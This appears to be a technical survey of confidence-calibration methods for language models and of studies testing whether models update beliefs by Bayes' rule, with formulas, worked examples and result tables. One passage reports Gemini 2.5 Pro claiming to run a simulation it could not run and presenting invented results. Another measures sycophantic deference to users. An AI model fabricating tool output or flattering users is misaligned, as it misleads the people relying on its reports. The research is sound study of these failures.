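A few hundred labels can be enough for isotonic regression. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) used 400 labelled questions per dataset, half to train a confidence score and half to fit the isotonic correction. ECE averaged 0.051 across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

All three methods assume that the new questions resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a model's answers with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time on the labelled questions. The correction then lowers 90% to 60%. If 85% of such answers are right on an easier set, the corrected confidence is 25 points too low, while the original would have been 5 points too high.

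Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested temperature scaling with Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions. ECE was 0.089 higher on average when a temperature was fitted on one set and used on another than when it was fitted and used on the same set. A company that fits a correction on a public benchmark should check it on its own users' questions before relying on it.

### Fitting the temperature to the pretrained model

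Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine, where only experts can supply them. Since pretrained models are often well calibrated, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use one in place of the labels. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), gives both models the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions. It then picks the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities *q* closest to the pretrained model's probabilities *p*, using only the questions on which both models prefer the same option:

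$$T^* = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{\substack{\text{questions where} \\ \text{the models agree}}} \; \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The three-option example shows why disagreements would distort the fit. The assistant gives A 84%. If the pretrained model gives A, B and C 63%, 23% and 14%, both models prefer A, and the best temperature is 2. On another question the assistant has the same scores, but the pretrained model gives 20%, 30% and 50%, so it prefers C. No temperature can lower the assistant's probability for A below 33%, and the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes all three options equally likely. Fitting both questions together gives a temperature of about 9, which would cut the assistant's confidence in A to 40% on both.

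The assistant's confidence would be too low because the pretrained model's probabilities reflect how often its own choices are right. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, so when the two disagree, the assistant is right more often than the pretrained model's probabilities imply. For example, if the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the assistant is right 60% of the time and the pretrained model 30%, then matching the pretrained model's confidence perfectly would still leave the assistant's confidence 0.2 × 30 = 6 points too low on average.

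With more than two options, the best temperature can be finite even when the pretrained model gives the assistant's choice less than an equal share of the probability, although Luo and colleagues state that it is always infinite in that case. If the pretrained model gave 30%, 60% and 10% in the example, the best temperature would be 9.5. That is still far too high, so the argument for leaving out disagreements holds.

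Luo and colleagues compared DACA with ordinary temperature scaling on the 57 subjects of MMLU, fitting a separate temperature for each subject.

| Average ECE on MMLU | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

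DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. The labelled set for each subject was small, though, so with more labelled data temperature scaling might have done better than DACA.

DACA can also use a pretrained model unrelated to the assistant. On medical exam questions, using the small open-weight model Gemma-3-12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070, and two other pretrained models did almost as well. DACA also extends to free-text answers through P(True), which turns each answer into a two-option question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 0.310 to 0.052.

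One weakness of DACA is that it fits its temperature only on questions where the two models agree, but applies it to every question. The later *DiCal* (2026) also fits a single temperature without labels, but uses differences between the two models' inner layers as well as their final probabilities.

### Scoring the assistant's answer with the pretrained model

BaseCal uses the pretrained model's probabilities directly as the confidence. The assistant writes an answer, and the pretrained model reads the question and the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token. The confidence is the average over the *n* tokens:

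$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{pretrained}}(w_t \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

This requires running a second model of the same size on every answer. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues also trained a projection, a single linear function that estimates the pretrained model's last-layer activations from the assistant's. The pretrained model's output layer then turns these estimates into probabilities. Training the projection requires questions but no answer key, and both models stay frozen.

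Tan and colleagues tested three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions and MMLU. BaseCal reduced ECE by 42.9% on average compared with what the paper calls the best unsupervised baselines. That figure matches the drop from an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence to 0.164 for BaseCal. The projection averaged 0.186, which is 35.3% lower than stated confidence. Compared with the assistants' own token probabilities, BaseCal reduced ECE by 55.7% and the projection reduced it by 49.8%.

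The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much error remained.

| ECE | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| Stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.269 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.201 |
| BaseCal, projection | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| BaseCal, pretrained model | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
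| Temperature scaling with labels | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, BaseCal nearly matched temperature scaling with labels. On the other three datasets it was far behind, and an average error of 25 or 30 points is too large for most uses. BaseCal's advantage is that it carries over to new questions. In the tests where a temperature fitted on another dataset raised ECE by 0.089, the projection's ECE hardly changed. BaseCal also worked better with larger models, reducing ECE from 0.209 to 0.044 with Qwen2.5-72B on TriviaQA.

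BaseCal may not work with models that reason at length before answering, which is a serious limit because many current models do. Zollo and colleagues used the pretrained versions of five Qwen3 reasoning models to score those models' replies. The AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43 when the score covered the whole reply, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. It was between 0.46 and 0.51, about chance, when the score covered only the final answer. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is too unlike the text the pretrained models learned from.

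### Using agreement in place of labels

Zollo and colleagues developed BASC, a different way to recalibrate without labels. The model answers each calibration question twice, and a program records 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. One result is nearly useless, but the average over many similar questions is informative. If the first answer has a token probability near 0.9 on 50 questions, and the second answer agrees on 35 of them, the corrected confidence for 0.9 is about 0.7. Isotonic regression does this averaging over the whole range of token probabilities. After calibration, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

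Correcting token probabilities this way can't improve their ranking, so a second version of BASC trains a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's activations, then corrects the classifier's output. A third version feeds the question and answer to another, open-weight model and uses that model's activations, so it works with a chatbot that returns only text. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets, two of mathematics and three of factual or science questions.

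| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by BASC | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC classifier, model's own activations | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| BASC classifier, another model's activations | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.705 |
| The same kind of classifier, trained on labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
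| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Isotonic regression cut the ECE of token probabilities by almost two thirds, but AUROC fell slightly because the method gives some answers the same confidence. The classifiers ranked answers better and had lower Brier scores, though their ECE was slightly higher. Repeated sampling ranked answers best by a wide margin, so a single answer still provides much less information than many samples.

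BASC learns to predict agreement, so it gives high confidence to mistakes that a model makes every time. It is also sensitive to changes in the questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other, the corrected token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the uncorrected 0.101. The classifier version did better, at 0.095.

### Reading accuracy and steering confidence

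In March 2026, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* examined why a model's stated confidence is so often wrong when its activations contain better information. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the share of correct answers served as the model's true chance of success on that question.

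To find the accuracy signal, the paper fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict this share. The probe used the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The weights of a probe define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it was below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the two signals are close to unrelated.

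The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions depends on the prompt and on how researchers measure the directions. The paper also computed each direction as the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, or between high and low accuracy. Measured this way, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also told it to solve the problem. The paper attributes this change to interference from reasoning, but its printed prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, so the request to solve the problem may be enough to cause the change.

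To steer stated confidence, the researchers asked each question under 11 prompts that encouraged anything from great caution to great confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations of replies with confidence below 25% from the average activations of replies with confidence above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. Adding a multiple of this average difference to the activations raises stated confidence, and subtracting a multiple lowers it. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral's average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%.

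The calibration method combines the probe and the steering:

1. The probe estimates the model's chance of answering correctly, and isotonic regression corrects this estimate.
2. A curve measured on other questions gives the steering strength that produces this confidence on average. For example, Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 45% without steering and 55% at a strength of 0.25, so a target of 55% calls for 0.25.
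3. The model states its confidence with this steering in a separate run, so the steering can't affect its answer.

The paper compared the method with SteerConf, which uses only prompts. SteerConf prompts the model for its confidence with several cautious and confident wordings, then combines the replies.

| ECE on mathematics problems | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Probe and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
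| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Steering reduced ECE by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, while SteerConf made Llama's calibration much worse. However, steering had an advantage in this comparison because its probe learned from labelled answers, and SteerConf used none. The probe also supplies all the information about accuracy, so a developer who needs only a number could report the probe's corrected estimate without steering. Steering is useful mainly when the model itself has to express the confidence.

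People often judge a model's confidence from its wording, without asking for a number. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single direction in a model's activations controls how doubtful an answer sounds. To find it, they had another language model rate the doubt expressed in each answer, then subtracted the average activations for the questions with the least doubtful answers from the average for those with the most doubtful. Their method adds this direction when semantic entropy is high but the wording sounds certain, and adds more of it when the mismatch is larger.

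Across four models and three sets of factual questions, this reduced confident wrong answers by about 30%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 32.4% of replies to 22.3%, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4% and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. About two thirds of the reduction came from questions the model no longer answered wrongly, mostly because it refused, and the rest came from wrong answers that now sounded doubtful. On one set of questions, adding the doubt direction reduced confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 26.2%, while adding random vectors of similar size reduced them only to 35.2%.

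### Scale, ranking and access

Luo et al. and Tan et al. both report that answers above a fixed confidence threshold were more accurate after their corrections. This does not show that the corrections improved the ranking of answers, because a correction that lowers every confidence also reduces the number of answers that reach a threshold such as 0.9. A user could have got a similar result by raising the threshold on the original confidences.

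For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, BaseCal and temperature scaling with labels had nearly the same ECE, but BaseCal had a lower Brier score on the same answers (0.147 versus 0.202), so it must have separated right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA, their Brier scores were 0.172 and 0.170, so BaseCal had no such advantage.

A user who has only the text of the replies can fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to stated confidence or agreement, but this helps only if the original scores have some ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's stated confidence on questions about tables had almost none, so an accurate correction would give nearly every answer the same confidence, the model's average accuracy. To find the errors, the user would need a new source of information, such as repeated answers or a classifier like BASC's.

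| Method | Needs labelled answers | Works with text only | Can improve the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | No, needs the options' probabilities | Slightly, with three or more options |
| Platt scaling | Yes | Yes | No, if higher raw confidence still gives higher corrected confidence |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | Yes | No, and ties can weaken it |
| DACA | No | No, needs the options' probabilities and a pretrained model | Slightly, with three or more options |
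| BaseCal, pretrained model | No | Only if the assistant's pretrained version is available | Yes |
| BaseCal, projection | No | No, needs activations and the pretrained model's weights | Yes |
| BASC with a classifier | No | Yes, with another model's activations | Yes |
| Probe and steering | Yes | No, needs activations | Yes |

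## Tests of whether models follow Bayes' rule on their own

When new evidence arrives, a calibrated model also has to change its confidence by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Recent reasoning models come very close to that amount when the problem supplies all the probabilities. Older models, and recent ones that answer without reasoning, are often far off.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of another:

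$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a database caused a crash, so the odds are 1 to 4. A warning appears in 60% of crashes that the database causes and 10% of other crashes, a likelihood ratio of 6. If the warning appears, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A second clue with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 12 to 4, or 75%, but only if the two clues are independent once the cause is known. If the second clue always accompanies the first, the probability stays at 60%.

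Researchers ask the model for its probabilities after it has seen the evidence and measure how far they are from the posterior given by Bayes' rule. If they invent the problem, they know the true likelihoods and can calculate the posterior exactly. Otherwise, they ask the model separately for its prior and likelihoods and combine these by Bayes' rule, which tests only whether the model's own probabilities are consistent with each other.

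### Bets that expose incoherent probabilities

Some sets of probabilities can't all be right. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. Someone who trusted those probabilities should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They would pay $1.10 and always get back $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever the probabilities break the basic axioms of probability.

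*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, University of Oxford, 2026) looked for Dutch books in forecasts of political, economic and social events. It tested three rules with ten scenarios each. The table shows violations by Gemini 2.5 Pro when it answered the two questions in separate chats.

| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |
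| A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event must get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When the related questions were split across separate chats, the violation rate exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When the model answered them all in one chat, violations fell to 3 of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and 1 for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from 2026. The third model, Qwen-2.5-32B, also improved markedly.

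The rate for separate chats probably overstates the problem. The test counts any deviation, and the models answered with some randomness, so the same question asked twice could get different numbers. One pair of questions was also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The rate within one chat is low because a model that can see its earlier 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. This shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that the 35% was a stable estimate.

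In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure how incoherent models' probabilities are. They asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit about tenfold. The method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it works on events that haven't happened yet.

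A user can apply the first rule by asking about an event and its opposite in separate chats. Gemini gave a 35% chance that a blockade would happen and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. The second answer implies a 12% chance of a blockade, and averaging 12% with 35% gives 23.5%. Replacing 35% and 88% with 23.5% and 76.5% lowers the total squared error by 0.026 whether or not the blockade happens. Averaging always lowers this error when the two answers don't add up to 100%, but only slightly if they nearly do.

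### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In the first, a model tried to identify one of 40 animals by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. It kept a changing list of candidate animals and rated how well each fitted all the answers so far. For comparison, the researchers asked the model for the probability of each answer separately, given each animal, and multiplied the probabilities for that animal. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for three answers would give a combined likelihood of 0.36.

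This comparison tests only internal consistency, and multiplying the probabilities can be a mistake. A model that is 70% sure that an animal swims may, for the same reason, be 70% sure that the animal crosses rivers. The probability of both is then close to 70%, but multiplying gives 49%.

The second game, ProteinWorld, avoids this difficulty because all its probabilities are known. The researchers generated five fictional worlds, each with eight kinds of protein, and used every protein as the hidden answer once, for 40 runs. The prompt gave the model the prior, the distribution of each protein's properties and how each experiment's results depended on them. The model chose up to six experiments and stated its probabilities after each result.

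In a smaller example, four proteins started with equal probability, and one experiment returned −1.47. That result was about 29 times as probable for the protein Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. The posterior odds were therefore 29 to 1, or 96.7% for Xylocorein. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%, as if the likelihood ratio had been 1.8. With reasoning, the model gave the exact answer.

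The full runs followed the same pattern. The five models that answered without reasoning all moved far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. At the end of both games, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that also chose its own questions or experiments. The newer models often picked the right protein but gave it the wrong probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

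The three models that had a reasoning mode gave almost exact probabilities for the proteins when it was switched on, regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Gemma-4-31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or replies cut off at the length limit. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already right, which would take a lot of compute in a long investigation.

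Reasoning helped less in the animal game, although Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The comparison is also harder to interpret in this game, because the researchers used token probabilities when the models answered without reasoning and the models' own stated probabilities when they reasoned. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the researchers measured confidence.

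### When there is no formula to apply

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the usual solution is to simulate the experiment many times and count how often each result occurs. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without the ability to run Python code. The table shows the model's probabilities for one example after two experiments. The last row, calculated from these figures, gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, which is itself a simulation.

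| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognized that it needed a simulation, described running one, and reported invented results, although it had no way to run code. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average properties of each protein and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the answer. This is a serious error because later evidence can't correct it, since prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. The divergence in that column is so high because it penalizes such exclusions heavily.

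When it could run code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and came very close to the reference. Over the full set of runs, it matched the Bayesian program. Not every model invents simulation output. Gemma-4-31B recognized that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that strict external tracking of a model's beliefs may no longer be necessary. In an animal-guessing game, they compared BED-LLM, which keeps the probabilities in a separate program, with a single prompt that told the model to list possible animals and ask the most informative question. With three recent reasoning models, the prompt led to the correct animal about as often as BED-LLM did, and sometimes more often. The comparison covers one game and measures correct guesses, not the quality of the probabilities. They still recommend keeping a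 written record of the current probabilities, because models are inconsistent across chats and people may want to inspect the intermediate results.

### Updates of the wrong size

Earlier tests found that models often changed their probabilities in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", and the model has to predict whether their favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. Bayes' rule requires the resulting change in the model's log odds to equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

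The correlation between the models' updates and those Bayes' rule requires was positive for every model and generally rose with size, for example from 0.66 for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for the one with 8 billion. But a correlation can be perfect even if every update is half as large as it should be. The updates were too small, with slopes between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in the paper's main comparison, where 1 would be correct. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by about 2.7. Some of this shortfall may be an artefact, because random error in the measured likelihoods flattens the slope.

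In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama-3.1-70B's belief updates in two-player poker were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. They collected 1,084 of the model's estimates of an opponent's hand and compared them with one posterior based only on the cards and another that also accounted for the opponent's actions. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the correct figure was 66%.

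The error on trash hands is a failure to use base rates, since weak hands are common. The errors in updating are harder to interpret, because a posterior based on the opponent's actions depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays. Assuming more bluffing, for example, would change the correct posterior.

A model that starts from a poor prior can also appear to update incorrectly when it doesn't. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule as the flips accumulated, and most of their deviations came from poor priors. Enough flips can correct for a poor prior, but most practical decisions provide far less evidence.

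### Forecasts that drift without new evidence

A Bayesian forecaster can't learn anything by inventing data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate this with a drug trial of 100 patients, half of whom have finished. A company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results one at a time. The model's forecast may move after each invented patient, but the average over all the results it might have invented must stay where it was:

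$$p_n = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{n+k}\,]$$

Under the martingale property, the forecast after *n* real patients equals the average forecast after *k* more invented ones.

Suppose the model forecasts a 60% chance that the next patient given a drug will recover. If the forecast rises to 62% after an invented recovery and falls to 57% after an invented failure, the average forecast is 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 57 = 60%, as it should be. If it rises to 64% after the recovery instead, the average is 61.2%, so the drug looks better on average without any new patient data.

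Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. Given 50 real coin flips, most models satisfied the property over the next 25 flips they generated, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 generated flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

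Longer sequences are a harder test because one error can affect everything after it. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps, and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences, so their negative results are stronger evidence than failures on long sequences would be.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. A constant average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, because individual sequences can still update wrongly.

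### Deference to a user's opinion

Sycophancy is hard to measure because another person's opinion can be real evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence by changing who holds the opinion. The model first estimates how likely an outcome is given some evidence. It then answers again after reading that a named stranger believes the outcome will occur, and again after the user writes "I believe" it will. If the two opinions are equally informative, any additional shift towards the user's opinion, compared with the stranger's, is sycophancy. The tasks were to predict how conversations would end and to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

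The extra movement, measured in log-odds, varied greatly between models. The last column shows what it would do to a probability of 50%.

| Model | Extra shift towards the user | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.624 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 0.201 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.075 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.069 | 52% |

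For the smallest model, the shift fell to 0.350 when the researchers asked each question five times with some randomness, so the exact figures depend on the method.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior and likelihoods and calculated the posterior these implied. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the stated posterior typically differed from the calculated one by 20 points for GPT-4o-mini and 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by less than 6 points for any model. It increased the error where the model's estimate was too high and usually reduced it where the estimate was too low, mostly because raising an estimate that is already too high moves it further from the calculated posterior.

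The paper also tests a correction that leaves the model frozen. It adjusts the prior with isotonic regression, then multiplies the posterior odds by the same factor by which the prior odds changed. For example, if a prior of 60% becomes 40%, a posterior of 80% becomes 64%. Correcting the prior alone made the model's probabilities less consistent, while correcting both reduced the measured error. But the correction multiplies the stated and calculated posterior odds by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The model still misjudges the strength of the evidence by as much as before, and the error is smaller only because the same ratio of odds corresponds to a smaller difference in probability near 0% or 100%.

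### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether the models reasoned before answering. Filbry and colleagues tested the same models with and without reasoning, and even those released in 2026 updated badly without it. Falck and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and the Llama 3.1 models in the other martingale test and the poker study date from 2024. None of these models had a reasoning mode, and the martingale tests used their immediate predictions, so they could not write out a calculation first. Tools matter when the calculation is too long to do in writing. Developers can also train models to imitate Bayesian updates, as in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026).

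The tasks also differ in ways that may still matter with better models. In ProteinWorld, the model is given every likelihood and has to compute a posterior, so a model that can recognize and solve a statistics problem will do well. In poker, the model has to estimate how often an opponent bluffs, a number it can't get by running code. It is also unclear whether a model that applies Bayes' rule when asked for a posterior applies it unprompted in ordinary conversation.

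Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to update on evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own probabilities.

This can happen when those probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model estimates that each of two symptoms multiplies the odds of a disease by four, and treats the symptoms as independent although they nearly always occur together. Starting from even odds, applying Bayes' rule exactly gives 16 to 1, or 94%. A cruder update that stopped at 4 to 1, or 80%, would be more accurate.

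### Coherent but wrong

Coherence is a much weaker requirement than calibration. A model that gives every event 90% and its opposite 10% can't lose to a Dutch book on those pairs, even if the events rarely happen. Coherence also doesn't guarantee that a model acts on its probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests this separately, and notes that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

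Outside constructed problems, the likelihoods are usually estimates. Nobody knows exactly how much more probable a report of troop movements is if an invasion is coming, and small errors compound. If the prior odds of an invasion are 1 to 32, or 3%, and five independent reports each double them, the correct posterior is 50%. A model that estimates that each report triples the odds will reach 88%. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly and would pass any test based on its own likelihoods, so only a comparison with real outcomes could reveal the mistake.

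## Experiments that apply Bayes' rule from outside the model

Bayes' rule is simple to program, so ordinary code can do the updating while the language model supplies only the probabilities. This makes the arithmetic correct, but the accuracy of the answer still depends on the model's estimates. In a direct test on real forecasting questions, this approach did worse than letting a model revise its own written forecast. Reported results are better for systems that estimate likelihoods from repeated answers or labelled examples, although it is harder to tell how much of their success is due to Bayes' rule.

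### Splitting the work between a model and a program

A typical system works like this:

1. The program starts with a prior for each hypothesis, which may come from a person, a market price or the model.
2. The system gathers evidence, for example by searching the web.
3. The model estimates how probable that evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.
4. The program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the system either stops or goes back to step 2.

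*Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026) explains why a program might need likelihoods from a model instead of its conclusion. Suppose a model reads a CV and gives an 80% chance that the applicant is qualified. That figure already includes a prior absorbed from the training text. Amin suggests that this prior may be about 50%, whereas only 5% to 10% of applicants for software jobs are good enough to hire. If the prior is 50%, the CV multiplied the odds by 4. Starting from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the same CV gives odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%.

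Amin also claims to prove that nobody can make this correction from the model's 80%, partly because it gives only the ratio of the likelihoods. But Bayes' rule needs only their ratio, as the example shows. The obstacle is that nobody knows the hidden prior. An employer with enough records of past applicants could get around this with Platt scaling, which adds a constant that can correct for the base rate.

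Amin gets the likelihoods by telling the model to assume that the applicant is, for example, qualified, and to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the CV is of such a person. The model rates each level of quality in a separate call, so it can't simply pick one level over the others. Amin then takes the median rating of five models, which limits the influence of any one model's bias.

Amin reports that on 1,000 CVs this method cut costs by $294,000, or 34%, compared with the best single model. Amin credits 51% of the saving to combining models, 43% to sequential updating and 20% to extra phone interviews when the models disagreed. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they overlap, but much of the saving evidently came from using five models instead of one. The saving also depends on doubtful cost figures. Amin's $40,000 for a hiring mistake is an estimate of what a bad hire costs, but the paper's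 introduction also uses it as the cost of rejecting a good applicant.

### Tempering

Multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio after another is correct only if the findings are independent once the hypothesis is known. Search results often aren't, because many news sites repeat the same report. Tempering reduces the damage by raising each ratio to a power α, usually below 1. In log-odds form, the update is

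$$\ln\frac{b_T}{1-b_T} = \ln\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}$$

Here *b*₀ is the prior and *b* with the subscript *T* is the probability after *T* findings. The two *r*'s are the model's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how typical a finding would be if the event happened and if it didn't. Adding 0.5 to each rating keeps the ratio finite when a rating is 0.

Suppose the prior is 30% and the model rates each of two findings 8 if the event happens and 3 if it doesn't. Each likelihood ratio is 8.5/3.5 = 2.43. Without tempering, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.43 × 2.43² = 2.53, a probability of 72%. With an exponent of 0.35, they rise only to 0.80, or 44%.

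The right exponent depends on how much the findings overlap. If the second finding repeats the first, an exponent of 0.5 makes the two count as one, and the probability is 51%. If they are independent, the exponent should be 1. An exponent of 0.35 treats about three findings as one. A real search returns both copies and new information, so no single exponent can be right for all the findings.

### Murphy's comparison with a written belief

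Murphy tested this update against the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about future events in up to ten steps. Despite its name, the agent doesn't calculate with Bayes' rule. At each step, the model writes down a probability, how confident it is, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. In the same reply, it chooses an action, such as a web search. What it wrote down and the search results then go into its context for the next step.

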